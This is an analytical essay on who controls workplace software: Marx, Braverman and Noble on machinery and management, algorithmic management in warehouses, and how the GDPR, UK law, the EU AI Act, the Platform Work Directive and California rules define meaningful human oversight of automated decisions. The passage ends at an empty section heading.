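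The wholesaler could avoid much of this expense by paying an outside bookkeeping firm to take over when the agent fails. It should first ask how many invoices the firm's bookkeepers still process by hand, because the firm may also have bought an agent.

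## Whose control: workers, managers and owners

The wholesaler's managers will decide whether to keep the reviewers in practice or pay an outside bookkeeper, and they may not ask the reviewers. The warehouse staff have even less say over the software they work with. A program chooses the next item for each of them to fetch and times them. The firm can have complete control of that program while the program directs nearly every movement the staff make. The firm could truthfully say that its warehouse software is under human control, but only in the sense that the owners control it.

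### The tool and the machine

Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that a worker uses a tool in craft work, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him". A hand-loom weaver sets the loom's pace, while a weaver at power looms has to keep up with a steam engine that drives the whole mill at a speed the owner chooses.

Marx quoted evidence that owners used this power. In 1863 a member of parliament, speaking for workers' delegates from Lancashire and Cheshire, said that one person with two helpers had once minded two looms, but one person now minded three without help. That is four and a half times as many looms per person. The delegates had a reason to pick extreme cases, but the government's factory inspectors also reported that the work had become intense enough to damage workers' health.

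Andrew Ure, who admired the factory system, described the automatic factory both as workers skilfully tending a system of machines and as a vast automaton whose organs, people included, are all subordinate to a central source of power. Marx pointed out that these are different arrangements. He thought skilful tending was possible wherever people use machinery on a large scale, while the automaton was typical of capitalist factories. His complaint was therefore about who ran the machines and for what purpose. He mocked economists who treated any objection to how owners used machinery as an objection to machinery itself.

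### Braverman on planning and doing

Harry Braverman, an American who had worked as a coppersmith and steelworker, applied Marx's analysis to the twentieth century in his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. The book started labour-process theory, a field that studies how employers turn the hours they pay for into work, and who controls how people do that work.

Braverman's main target was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor wrote in 1903 that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, sets out three principles that Braverman found in Taylor's method. Managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They move the planning into an office, so workers only carry out the plans. They then use their monopoly of knowledge to prescribe each step of the job.

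Braverman thought that losing control of their work harmed workers, whatever they were paid. Clark and Judt write in *Revisiting Harry Braverman's Classic Labor and Monopoly Capital* that many readers have reduced his book to a "deskilling thesis", in which capitalism makes jobs ever simpler. Braverman himself considered that claim too simple.

The deskilling thesis has attracted most of the criticism. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, estimated that the average American job required the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling in 1900 and 11.2 in 1970. He used the same skill ratings for both years, so the rise comes entirely from people moving between occupations. Farm labourers and their foremen fell from 17.7% of the workforce to 1.3%, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.3% to 14.5%. Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019),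 however, reports substantial deskilling of production workers since the 1950s, which the usual comparison between white-collar and production workers had hidden. Both findings can be true, because a country's factories can lose skilled craft jobs while its workforce as a whole becomes more skilled.

Other critics think Braverman left things out. *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argues that he overlooked limits to deskilling, such as the difficulty of standardising services. Fellow radicals complained that the workers in his book do very little except suffer. Anderson, Ling and Brophy recall in *Introduction* that the sociologist Michael Burawoy thought Braverman concentrated too much on the objective side of work. Burawoy studied a machine shop and concluded that its managers could not rely on coercion to get work out of people.

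These disputes are mostly about skill, but a job can require more skill and still give the worker less control. A radiologist who reads scans at a rate set by software has years of training but doesn't decide how long to look at each scan. Braverman's point about planning and doing could therefore hold even where he was wrong about skill.

### How managers chose a machine tool

Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, describes how record-playback, a method of automating lathes that left more of the planning to the worker, lost out to numerical control. General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the motions on magnetic tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make more parts. Under numerical control, a programmer instead works out the tool's path from a drawing and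 writes it as code, so the machinist's skill is not recorded on the tape.

Noble maintains that record-playback was at least as reliable as numerical control and just as precise, to a thousandth of an inch. Hardly any firm wanted it. Someone who saw GE's demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put management firmly in charge of the process, and asked why management shouldn't be.

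That is good evidence of motive, but managers also had other reasons. As Noble acknowledges, numerical control could cut complex aircraft parts that record-playback could not, and it promised larger savings on labour and fixtures. The United States Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959 and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, so it is hard to know what the firms would have chosen with their own money.

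Managers who bought the machines gained less control than they had expected. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so operators still had to step in. Operators could also turn a dial that overrode the programmed speed, and in some shops they all set it at 70% or 80%. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130% of the speed they wanted, so a dial set at 70% or 80% produced 91% or 104% of that speed. Other managers locked the dials, but then had trouble producing finished parts because the work depended on the operators' adjustments.

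Noble's later book led to an exchange in The New York Review of Books in 1984. B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the tool and die industry, wrote that Noble's aircraft plants were not typical. He said about 90% of the machines were in small job shops, where an experienced machinist both planned the cuts and ran the machine. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, agreed that Noble overstated how far automation oppresses workers, but he disputed Kuttner's numbers. In a 1983 inventory, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. Kuttner's figure is doubtful, but his description of the job shops is still a useful objection because it shows that firms could use the machines without separating planning from doing.

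### Software that manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. It makes Taylor's method possible in jobs without a production line, because a phone or scanner can deliver the next instruction anywhere. Adams-Prassl's 2026 policy brief, *Regulating AI at Work*, applies the term to simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and to systems that only advise a human manager. The practice began in the gig economy, where people find single jobs through an app, and quickly spread to shops, warehouses and healthcare.

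How much discretion workers keep depends on how the system is designed. Adams-Prassl reports that applications that monitor productivity often lead to more intense work, stress and unsafe practices. He also describes a system at BT, the British telecommunications company, that assigns repair jobs to mobile engineers. BT designed it with the engineers and other groups. The engineers kept some say over their schedules and could respond to unforeseen events, and BT still made the savings it had hoped for. This favourable case shows that software can assign people's work without removing their discretion, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

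In Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026), a discussion among labour lawyers, Marta Otto argues that monitoring used to be occasional and visible, but is now continuous and hard for workers to see. She adds that data about one worker can shape the standards that software applies to others. Suppose one warehouse picker fetches 100 items an hour and another fetches 140. If the software sets each month's target at the previous month's average, the first target is 120. If the slower picker then meets each target and the faster one keeps the same pace, the next targets are 130 and 135, and they keep rising towards 140, even though nobody at the firm has decided that everyone should work as fast as its fastest employee.

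Managers can lose control along with the workers. Adams-Prassl warns that managers may not understand the systems they buy or how these can fail, and that it can become hard to tell whether the firm or one of its software suppliers is responsible for a decision.

### Two warehouses

Suppose the wholesaler has a northern and a southern warehouse that use the same software, with 40 pickers in each. The software sends each picker to a shelf, and the picker puts the item on a conveyor. The two managers have chosen different settings.

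| | Northern warehouse | Southern warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which orders to ship | Managers | Managers |
| Who sets the pace | Each picker, between 80 and 140 items an hour | The software, at 120 items an hour |
| Who chooses the next item | The software, but a picker can skip it and give a reason | The software |
| Who can stop the conveyor | Any picker | The shift manager |
| Who can change these settings | Managers | Managers |
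| Who updates the software | Its supplier | Its supplier |

A southern picker presses "confirm" 120 times an hour, but has no other button and can only use it to report that the work is done. An auditor who mistook these presses for human decisions would find a person in the loop at every step. The software directs the picker's actions much as a person with operative control directs a machine's.

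The southern warehouse could still meet both conditions of meaningful human control. Its software responds to the reasons of the managers and owners, who want the orders out by evening, and the manager understands the software and accepts responsibility for its effects. Whether that is enough depends on whose reasons are relevant. If a picker's aching back counts as a reason to slow down, the software doesn't respond to it and so fails the first condition.

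The northern pickers have operative control over their pace and the conveyor, but no control of delegation. The manager gave them their range of 80 to 140 items and can withdraw it at any time, just as she can lower the limits on the invoice agent. Noble describes an American experiment in which machine operators were given similar control and then lost it. They worked without foremen or a time clock, scheduled parts through the shop themselves and received some training in programming. After a few years, the company ended the arrangement without the union's agreement. It said that extending the experiment and its bonus would cost too much. A union official said the company was losing control of the workforce.

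To control the delegation, the northern pickers would need a right that the manager can't cancel alone, such as a clause in a collective agreement. They could get that right through bargaining, legislation or ownership of the warehouse.

### The case for managerial authority

A firm promises its customers goods by a certain day and bears the loss when it fails, so someone must be able to decide how fast the warehouse works. The owners can lose their investment, while the pickers are paid for their hours even if the wrong boxes go out. One manager is also easier to hold to account for the software's settings than a committee. The law broadly accepts this authority. Elena Gramano, another of the lawyers in the Wolters Kluwer discussion, says labour law developed around the idea that employers organise and control work to some extent. She and Otto want to limit that control rather than abolish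 it, and Otto says it should also be transparent and clearly connected to the task.

Owners are not the only people at risk, which weakens the argument from risk. An investor can spread money over 50 companies, but a picker usually has only one job and can't spread the risk of a back injury. The managers who make the decisions may also bear little of the owners' risk. Noble found that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had earned the money its supporters had forecast, and that one department could pass the hidden costs to another. A warehouse manager whose bonus depends on items per hour may similarly set a pace that costs the owners more in injuries and resignations than it earns them.

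### The case for consultation or co-determination

Consultation requires a firm to inform workers' representatives and listen to them before it decides, while co-determination requires their agreement on certain matters. Supporters argue that workers know things about the process that managers don't, and that people whom a system may hurt should have a say in it.

Adams-Prassl relies largely on consultation in his eight policy options, several of which would give workers in general protections like those the European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital platforms. Three of the options restrict what employers may do:

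- They could not monitor workers in private spaces, outside work or in conversations with their representatives, or use data to manipulate workers' emotions or discourage them from organising.
- They could use algorithmic management only where it was proportionate and necessary for the employment contract, a legal duty or the protection of someone's vital interests. A worker's consent would not be enough, since people who depend on a job can rarely refuse freely.
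- They could not let a system dismiss anyone automatically.

Two of the five options would require employers to tell workers, and separately their representatives, which systems they use, what data go in and how much weight each factor has. Another would give each worker a right to accurate decisions, with an explanation, a human review and a correction if the facts were wrong. The other two would require employers to consult representatives on the choice and configuration of a system, and to assess its effects on working conditions every year and publish a version of the results.

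In the southern warehouse, these rules would let the pickers find out why their target is 120, and let their representatives object before an update raised it to 130, but the manager could still raise it. Adams-Prassl treats consultation as a minimum and, in countries that already have co-determination, would extend it to cover algorithmic management. Otto goes further and wants workers' representatives to have binding powers, because individual rights over data leave the imbalance of power largely unchanged.

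However, workers' interests don't always coincide with good oversight. The machine operators who set their dials at 70% sometimes did so to protect their breaks rather than the work. Worker representatives speak for employees, not for small suppliers or shops with empty shelves. They also need funding for the time and training it takes to understand the software.

### The case for worker or public ownership

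Workers with a right to be consulted have a say only after someone else has chosen what the system is for. If the pickers owned the warehouse, they could use a gain in efficiency to shorten shifts instead of raising profit. Pasquinelli suggests that under a different economic system, automation might be used to achieve fair pay, useful goods and less waste. He also cites Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who want workers to take over the machinery. Worker ownership would remove the conflict between owners and workers over the purpose of the software, but not conflicts among the workers.

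Worker or public ownership of a firm does not guarantee that workers control its machines, though. A worker-owned warehouse still competes on price, and the manager its workers elect might set the pace at 120. The workers would also risk both their savings and their wages in the same firm. The Air Force, a public body, paid for numerical control. The Norwegian state owned the Kongsberg weapons factory, which Noble visited in 1978, yet the union there found that new computer systems always came with features it had to guard against, such as ways to measure individual workers' performance.

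### Whether participation improves oversight

Noble's comparison of the Kongsberg factory with GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, is the closest thing to a real version of the two warehouses. Both factories had about the same number of employees, made similar products and used the same types of machine, which were newer and let an operator edit the program on the spot.

At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and the controls were often locked. An operator who saw a mistake in a program could not correct it, so the machine made faulty parts. If a program failed at night, when the programmers were at home, the machine might stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, all the operators learned programming and routinely changed the programs for safety, quality or convenience. A programmer approved each corrected version before it went into the library. One programmer told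 Noble that he didn't mind the changes, because "the operator knows best".

Kongsberg's union had also prepared for the new technology. Its national union had hired a government-run computing centre to study it for the workers, and formal agreements gave the unions a right to take part in decisions about technology. A "data shop steward" examined every new system, and a colleague watched the steward in case he started to think like a technician or a manager.

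The comparison suggests that workers who can change a machine's instructions catch errors that others would miss or find too late. It is not a controlled test, since Kongsberg also had a powerful union, favourable laws and a close-knit town, and Noble calls the factory unusual even for Norway. In the American experiment without foremen, the scrap rate, turnover and absence all fell. These figures measure results more directly, but the operators also received a bonus, which may explain part of the improvement. Likewise, BT might have saved as much with a system designed without the engineers. All three cases concern machines or scheduling software, and none tested whether workers could catch an AI agent's mistakes.

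There is still good reason to expect participation to help with some errors, because workers often have what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which a distant overseer lacks, and a stop button gives them causal power. Suppose a supplier announces 12 pallets and only 10 arrive, but the screen in each warehouse shows "12 pallets received". A northern worker can correct the number, while a southern worker can only confirm it, and the invoice agent then pays for two pallets that never came. The reviewers upstairs miss the error because the invoice matches the delivery record.

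Workers' jobs also limit what they can detect. A warehouse picker can see a wrong count or a dangerous shelf, but not a slow rise in duplicate payments or a hiring system's bias against people with accents. Worker participation therefore adds to the work of reviewers and auditors but doesn't replace it.

The power to stop the conveyor also has a cost, which the wholesaler can estimate. If each of the 40 northern pickers fetches 120 items an hour, a five-minute stop delays 400 items. At 50 cents an item, that costs $200. If one stop in ten prevents a $5,000 batch of wrong deliveries, the average stop saves $500, more than it costs. The power to stop pays for itself as long as at least one stop in 25 prevents such a loss, even if some of the others are really rests.

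The firm could test this by giving southern pickers the northern settings in weeks chosen at random, then comparing wrong deliveries, injuries and output with those of the other weeks. If the settings made no difference to errors, the firm would have no grounds for saying they improved oversight. The pickers could still argue for them as fairer, because they have to keep up the pace.

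## What the law counts as human involvement

Suppose the southern warehouse dismisses a picker because software rated her too slow. She may have had no say in how the warehouse runs, but in Europe she can ask whether a person decided to dismiss her. The answer can determine whether the dismissal was lawful and whether the firm owes her an explanation. Some laws concern what a person contributed to the decision, while others concern whether the firm trained and equipped someone to oversee the software.

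### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

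A single click by a human is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, European regulators' guidelines require human involvement that is more than a symbolic gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), though it does not offer this guidance as legal interpretation. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to oversee it accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final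 decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's predictions.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

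The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the lender had made a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

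The reasoning could apply to companies that screen job applicants. Adams-Prassl describes firms that search criminal-record databases for employers with little or no manual checking and sometimes report the wrong person's record. If such a firm rates applicants and an employer rejects nearly everyone with a poor rating, the rating itself may count as the decision.

The court did not say what percentage of decisions must match a score before a decision-maker counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A manager who dismisses 49 of the 50 workers the software marks for dismissal looks dependent on it, but she might have checked each case and agreed 49 times. To prove that, the firm needs a record of what she looked at and why she agreed.

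### Uber's two reviewers

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers went to court in Amsterdam. Software had flagged them, but Uber said a specialised team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two team members had to agree to close an account. The first court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

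In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the drivers: it considered the reviews by Uber's staff not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's internal protocols required staff to examine facts beyond the software's findings before confirming a fraud. But Uber did not explain to the court how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.

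The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

One conversation with the driver therefore counted as more human involvement than a review by two people who had to agree. That seems right, because a reviewer who sees only the software's evidence is likely to repeat its mistakes, while a driver can explain that a suspicious detour avoided a closed road. But an interview would still fail the regulators' test if the interviewer had no power to keep the account open.

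The court also ruled on what Uber had to tell the three drivers. Metikoš explains that in these and related cases the court required companies to disclose the factors in a decision and their weights in general terms, with enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. A firm that adds a genuine reviewer can therefore owe the worker less of an explanation than one that adds none, even if the decision rests mostly on the software. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which had ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. The EU's AI Act has since added a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including those a person makes.

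In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL, the French authority that received the complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention in some account closures, namely temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent closures for low customer ratings. Uber replied that it has never automated a permanent closure, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber also said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

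A pending Dutch collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, would extend Article 22 to Uber's ordinary operations by treating the setting of a driver's pay for each ride, and the choice of which driver to offer it to, as unlawful automated decisions too. It is debatable whether one fare affects a driver significantly, but a year of fares obviously does. Nobody could review each of these decisions in the time a passenger is willing to wait, so if the claim succeeds, Uber might have to change how it sets pay rather than hire reviewers.

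### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance at work.

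The new wording puts into statute a test that regulators and courts had already applied. The larger change is to what happens when a decision fails the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describing it as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A firm may now generally let software make significant decisions about people, provided it tells them, lets them respond, and gives them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, don't apply to earlier decisions.

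Employers may not realise that these rules cover them. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An employer may believe that a manager's signature takes a decision outside the rules, and so never tell rejected applicants that they could ask for a review.

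In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law leaves serious gaps. One problem is that people often don't know that AI has affected them, so a right to challenge it is of little use. The committee wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" and wanted a reviewer with enough information and independence to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, which quotes this passage, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick advises a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity.

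The committee's demanding standard might require a firm to hide a worker's score from a manager until she has written down her own assessment, so that she doesn't anchor on the score. The committee also blamed the law for letting powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which may be less able to find faults. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee recommended requiring approval before anyone supplies or uses systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee's recommendations to the government are not yet law.

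### Five abilities under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design systems that people can oversee. This differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns whether a person contributed to a particular decision. High-risk uses under the AI Act include hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring workers' performance.

Article 14 lists five things an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They are easier to judge with an example, so suppose the manager of the southern warehouse oversees AI software that scores pickers and recommends some for dismissal.

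1. She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for faults. For example, she should know that a scanner with a failing battery makes its user look slow.
2. She must be able to remain aware of automation bias.
3. She must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the software gives a picker a score of 38, she should know whether that is a rank, a percentage or a forecast.
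4. She must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. She must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The first three abilities mostly concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while the last two concern causal power. The list largely leaves out self-control and fitting intentions. The manager could have all five abilities and still approve every dismissal because she has two minutes to review each one or gets a bonus for cutting staff. It is also odd for the law to require the second ability, since being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

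Article 26 covers some of what is missing by placing duties on the organisation that uses the system. An employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include time, though the amount isn't specified. The employer must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, stop using it temporarily if the system may pose a serious enough risk, report serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them.

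These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, the manager's five abilities are good practice but not required by the Act.

McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. That is partly unfair, because Article 26 describes the qualities the person needs, and authorities will be able to fine employers that ignore it. But the Act doesn't specify how many cases an overseer may handle or what share of errors they must catch, so an employer could comply on paper even if its overseer misses nearly every error.

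### Decisions that a human must make

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their account or contract, or any other decision that would harm them equally. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent or for what a contract requires.

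The directive also sets rules for oversight of the system as a whole. At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how its automated systems' decisions affect the people who work through it. It must employ enough people to do this, with the competence, training and authority to override the system, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Without this protection, reviewers may not override the system for fear of losing their jobs, a problem the AI Act mostly leaves unaddressed. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may include changing the system or stopping its use.

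Workers have a right to an explanation of significant decisions that an automated system made or supported, even if a human reviewed them. A platform that suspends an account or refuses payment must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of deciding the review, or offer compensation if correction isn't possible.

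EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties directly on a private company, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline may still have to rely on Article 22 and existing national law.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Uber's two reviewers might have failed the second requirement, since the Amsterdam court didn't learn what else they had considered.

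The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology must comply with these parts by 1 January 2027. They must then notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. As under Article 22, these duties do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would, among other things, have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

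### The invoice agent and a dismissal score

The wholesaler's two systems fare very differently under these rules.

| Rule | What the human must do | Invoice agent | Dismissal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on the decision | Only if a supplier is an individual | Yes, if the manager merely follows it |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Be meaningfully involved | Only if a supplier is an individual | Yes, if the manager merely follows it |
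| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, monitor and be able to override | No | Yes, from December 2027, if it is AI |
| Platform Work Directive | Decide on suspension or dismissal | No | Only for platform workers |
| California's regulations | Interpret, analyse and have authority | Rarely | Yes, unless a human is involved as defined |

The GDPR protects people, and most invoices come from companies, but a self-employed haulier is a person. If the agent rejects his invoice for the month and he can't pay his rent, he could argue that software alone has made a decision that significantly affects him. The wholesaler might reply that the decision was necessary for the contract, but it would then have to let him speak to someone who could reverse the decision.

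The AI Act doesn't list paying invoices as a high-risk use, so Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to oversee the agent, even though it can send thousands of dollars to a fraudster. The law leaves that risk to the wholesaler because the money is mostly its own. Share trading is an exception because a runaway program can disrupt a whole market, so EU rules require firms to be able to cancel its orders. Even with the same software, the wholesaler could move into a high-risk use. If it began using the agent's records of wrong deliveries to rank its warehouse staff, it would be monitoring their performance, which is on the list.

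For dismissals, suppose the wholesaler uses a simple formula:

score = items per hour − 5 × errors − 10 × days absent

A wholesaler might use software that scores warehouse pickers on the number of items they fetch an hour, minus 5 points for each error and 10 for each day's absence. The software recommends dismissing anyone who scores below 70. A picker who fetches 110 items an hour, with four errors and three days' absence, scores 110 − 20 − 30 = 60. If the manager signs the dismissal letter without looking further, this is profiling followed by a solely automated decision. The wholesaler would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and an employee's consent is unlikely to count.

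Without the absences, the picker would have scored 90. If she was ill on those days, the formula may have used data about her health. British law would otherwise permit the automated dismissal with safeguards, but it restricts such decisions much more tightly when they use health data. The manager could avoid the restriction by becoming meaningfully involved in the decision, which would probably lead her to ask why the picker was absent.

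The AI Act might not apply to this formula, because people wrote the whole rule and the Act excludes software that only carries out such rules. Adams-Prassl warns of this gap, and adds that the Act is product safety law that gives individuals few meaningful rights. If the wholesaler replaced the formula with a model trained on past dismissals, the Act would apply from December 2027, even though the formula can be just as unfair to the picker. The model's provider couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by calling the score merely preparatory, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

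If she worked through a delivery platform, the Platform Work Directive would require a human to make the decision. As a warehouse employee, she doesn't have that protection.

### Green's objection

These tests assume that a suitably placed person can do what the law requires. Ben Green disputed this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued, as Crick summarises, that the policies often give people oversight tasks that research suggests they can't perform reliably.

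Green's second point is that such rules can make matters worse. A government may allow a questionable algorithm on condition that a person checks it. If the person can't find its errors, the condition reassures the public and gives officials a reason to go ahead, but it doesn't make the algorithm safe. When harm follows, officials can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu had made a related criticism in *Human Control over Automation* (2020), arguing that the EU's policy documents ignored earlier research on the limits of human control. She also warned that human oversight would become harder to challenge once legal procedures depended on it.

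Several cases in the EDPS guidance support Green's argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the algorithm's choice, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on automatic comparisons of income records. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued rather than accuracy.

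Organisational reform would have helped in both cases. It is harder to see how it would address the findings of a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some of them received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. According to the EDPS, the researchers did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Giving someone the power to override a system does little for the picker if that person sees no reason to use it.

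Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A firm has no electorate, so the last step doesn't transfer easily, though workers' representatives or a regulator could take the public's place. The firm can still produce the proof. The wholesaler could apply its dismissal score to last year's staff without acting on the results, and check how often it flags people for dismissal whom a careful investigation would keep. It could also test managers with planted mistakes, as it might test its invoice reviewers. If the managers find few of them, the wholesaler shouldn't cite their review as a reason to use the score. The British committee's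 proposal for prior approval would give the firm less control over the decision, but the approving authority would still need to insist on this kind of evidence rather than a description of the override button.

### What oversight can still do

Oversight can prevent some harm even when managers miss most errors. Suppose the score produces 20 wrong recommendations for dismissal a year. Managers catch six, seven of the other 14 workers appeal, and four win. Ten of the 20 keep their jobs, and each would probably think the human review worth having.

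Green's supporters could reply that 20 wrongful dismissals is the wrong baseline. If managers without the score would wrongly dismiss only five people a year, the firm has doubled that number by adopting the score and its safeguards together. Oversight reduces wrongful dismissals if the firm would have used the score anyway, but contributes to them if the firm used the score only because someone would be checking it.

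Tests before use can also miss a fault that appears after an update or affects only a few people. The EDPS therefore treats oversight as a complement to testing and warns firms not to use it to compensate for a defective system. Crick also cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people serve different purposes in automated systems. Some correct errors, while others justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow the process down. A manager who is poor at spotting a bad score might still be good at hearing an appeal, because the worker brings information that the software never had. The driver whom Uber interviewed at least had a chance to provide such information.

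An appeal comes after the harm, however, and many people never make one. A suspended driver who wins after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income, and a worker who doesn't know that software scored her won't know what to contest. Appeals therefore can't replace proof that the system works. The Platform Work Directive partly requires both. Workers get reasons and a review, and platforms must examine their systems every two years, but thousands of decisions can take effect before an examination.

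## Keeping the power to limit or withdraw the system

When a firm finds a serious fault in a system, it can act on it only if it can still restrict the system or do without it. A firm can lose that ability without deciding to. At the wholesaler, the invoice agent improves, so the manager moves a reviewer to other work. A clerk who knew the old procedure retires, and nobody replaces her. The firm cancels its licence for the old accounting program, which nobody has opened for a year. Suppliers come to expect payment within three days and offer discounts in return. Each step saves money, but together they leave the wholesaler hardly able to run without the agent.

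*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one cause, which it calls anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the human ability to do it, even before the AI is ready.

### When removing the reviewers looks sensible

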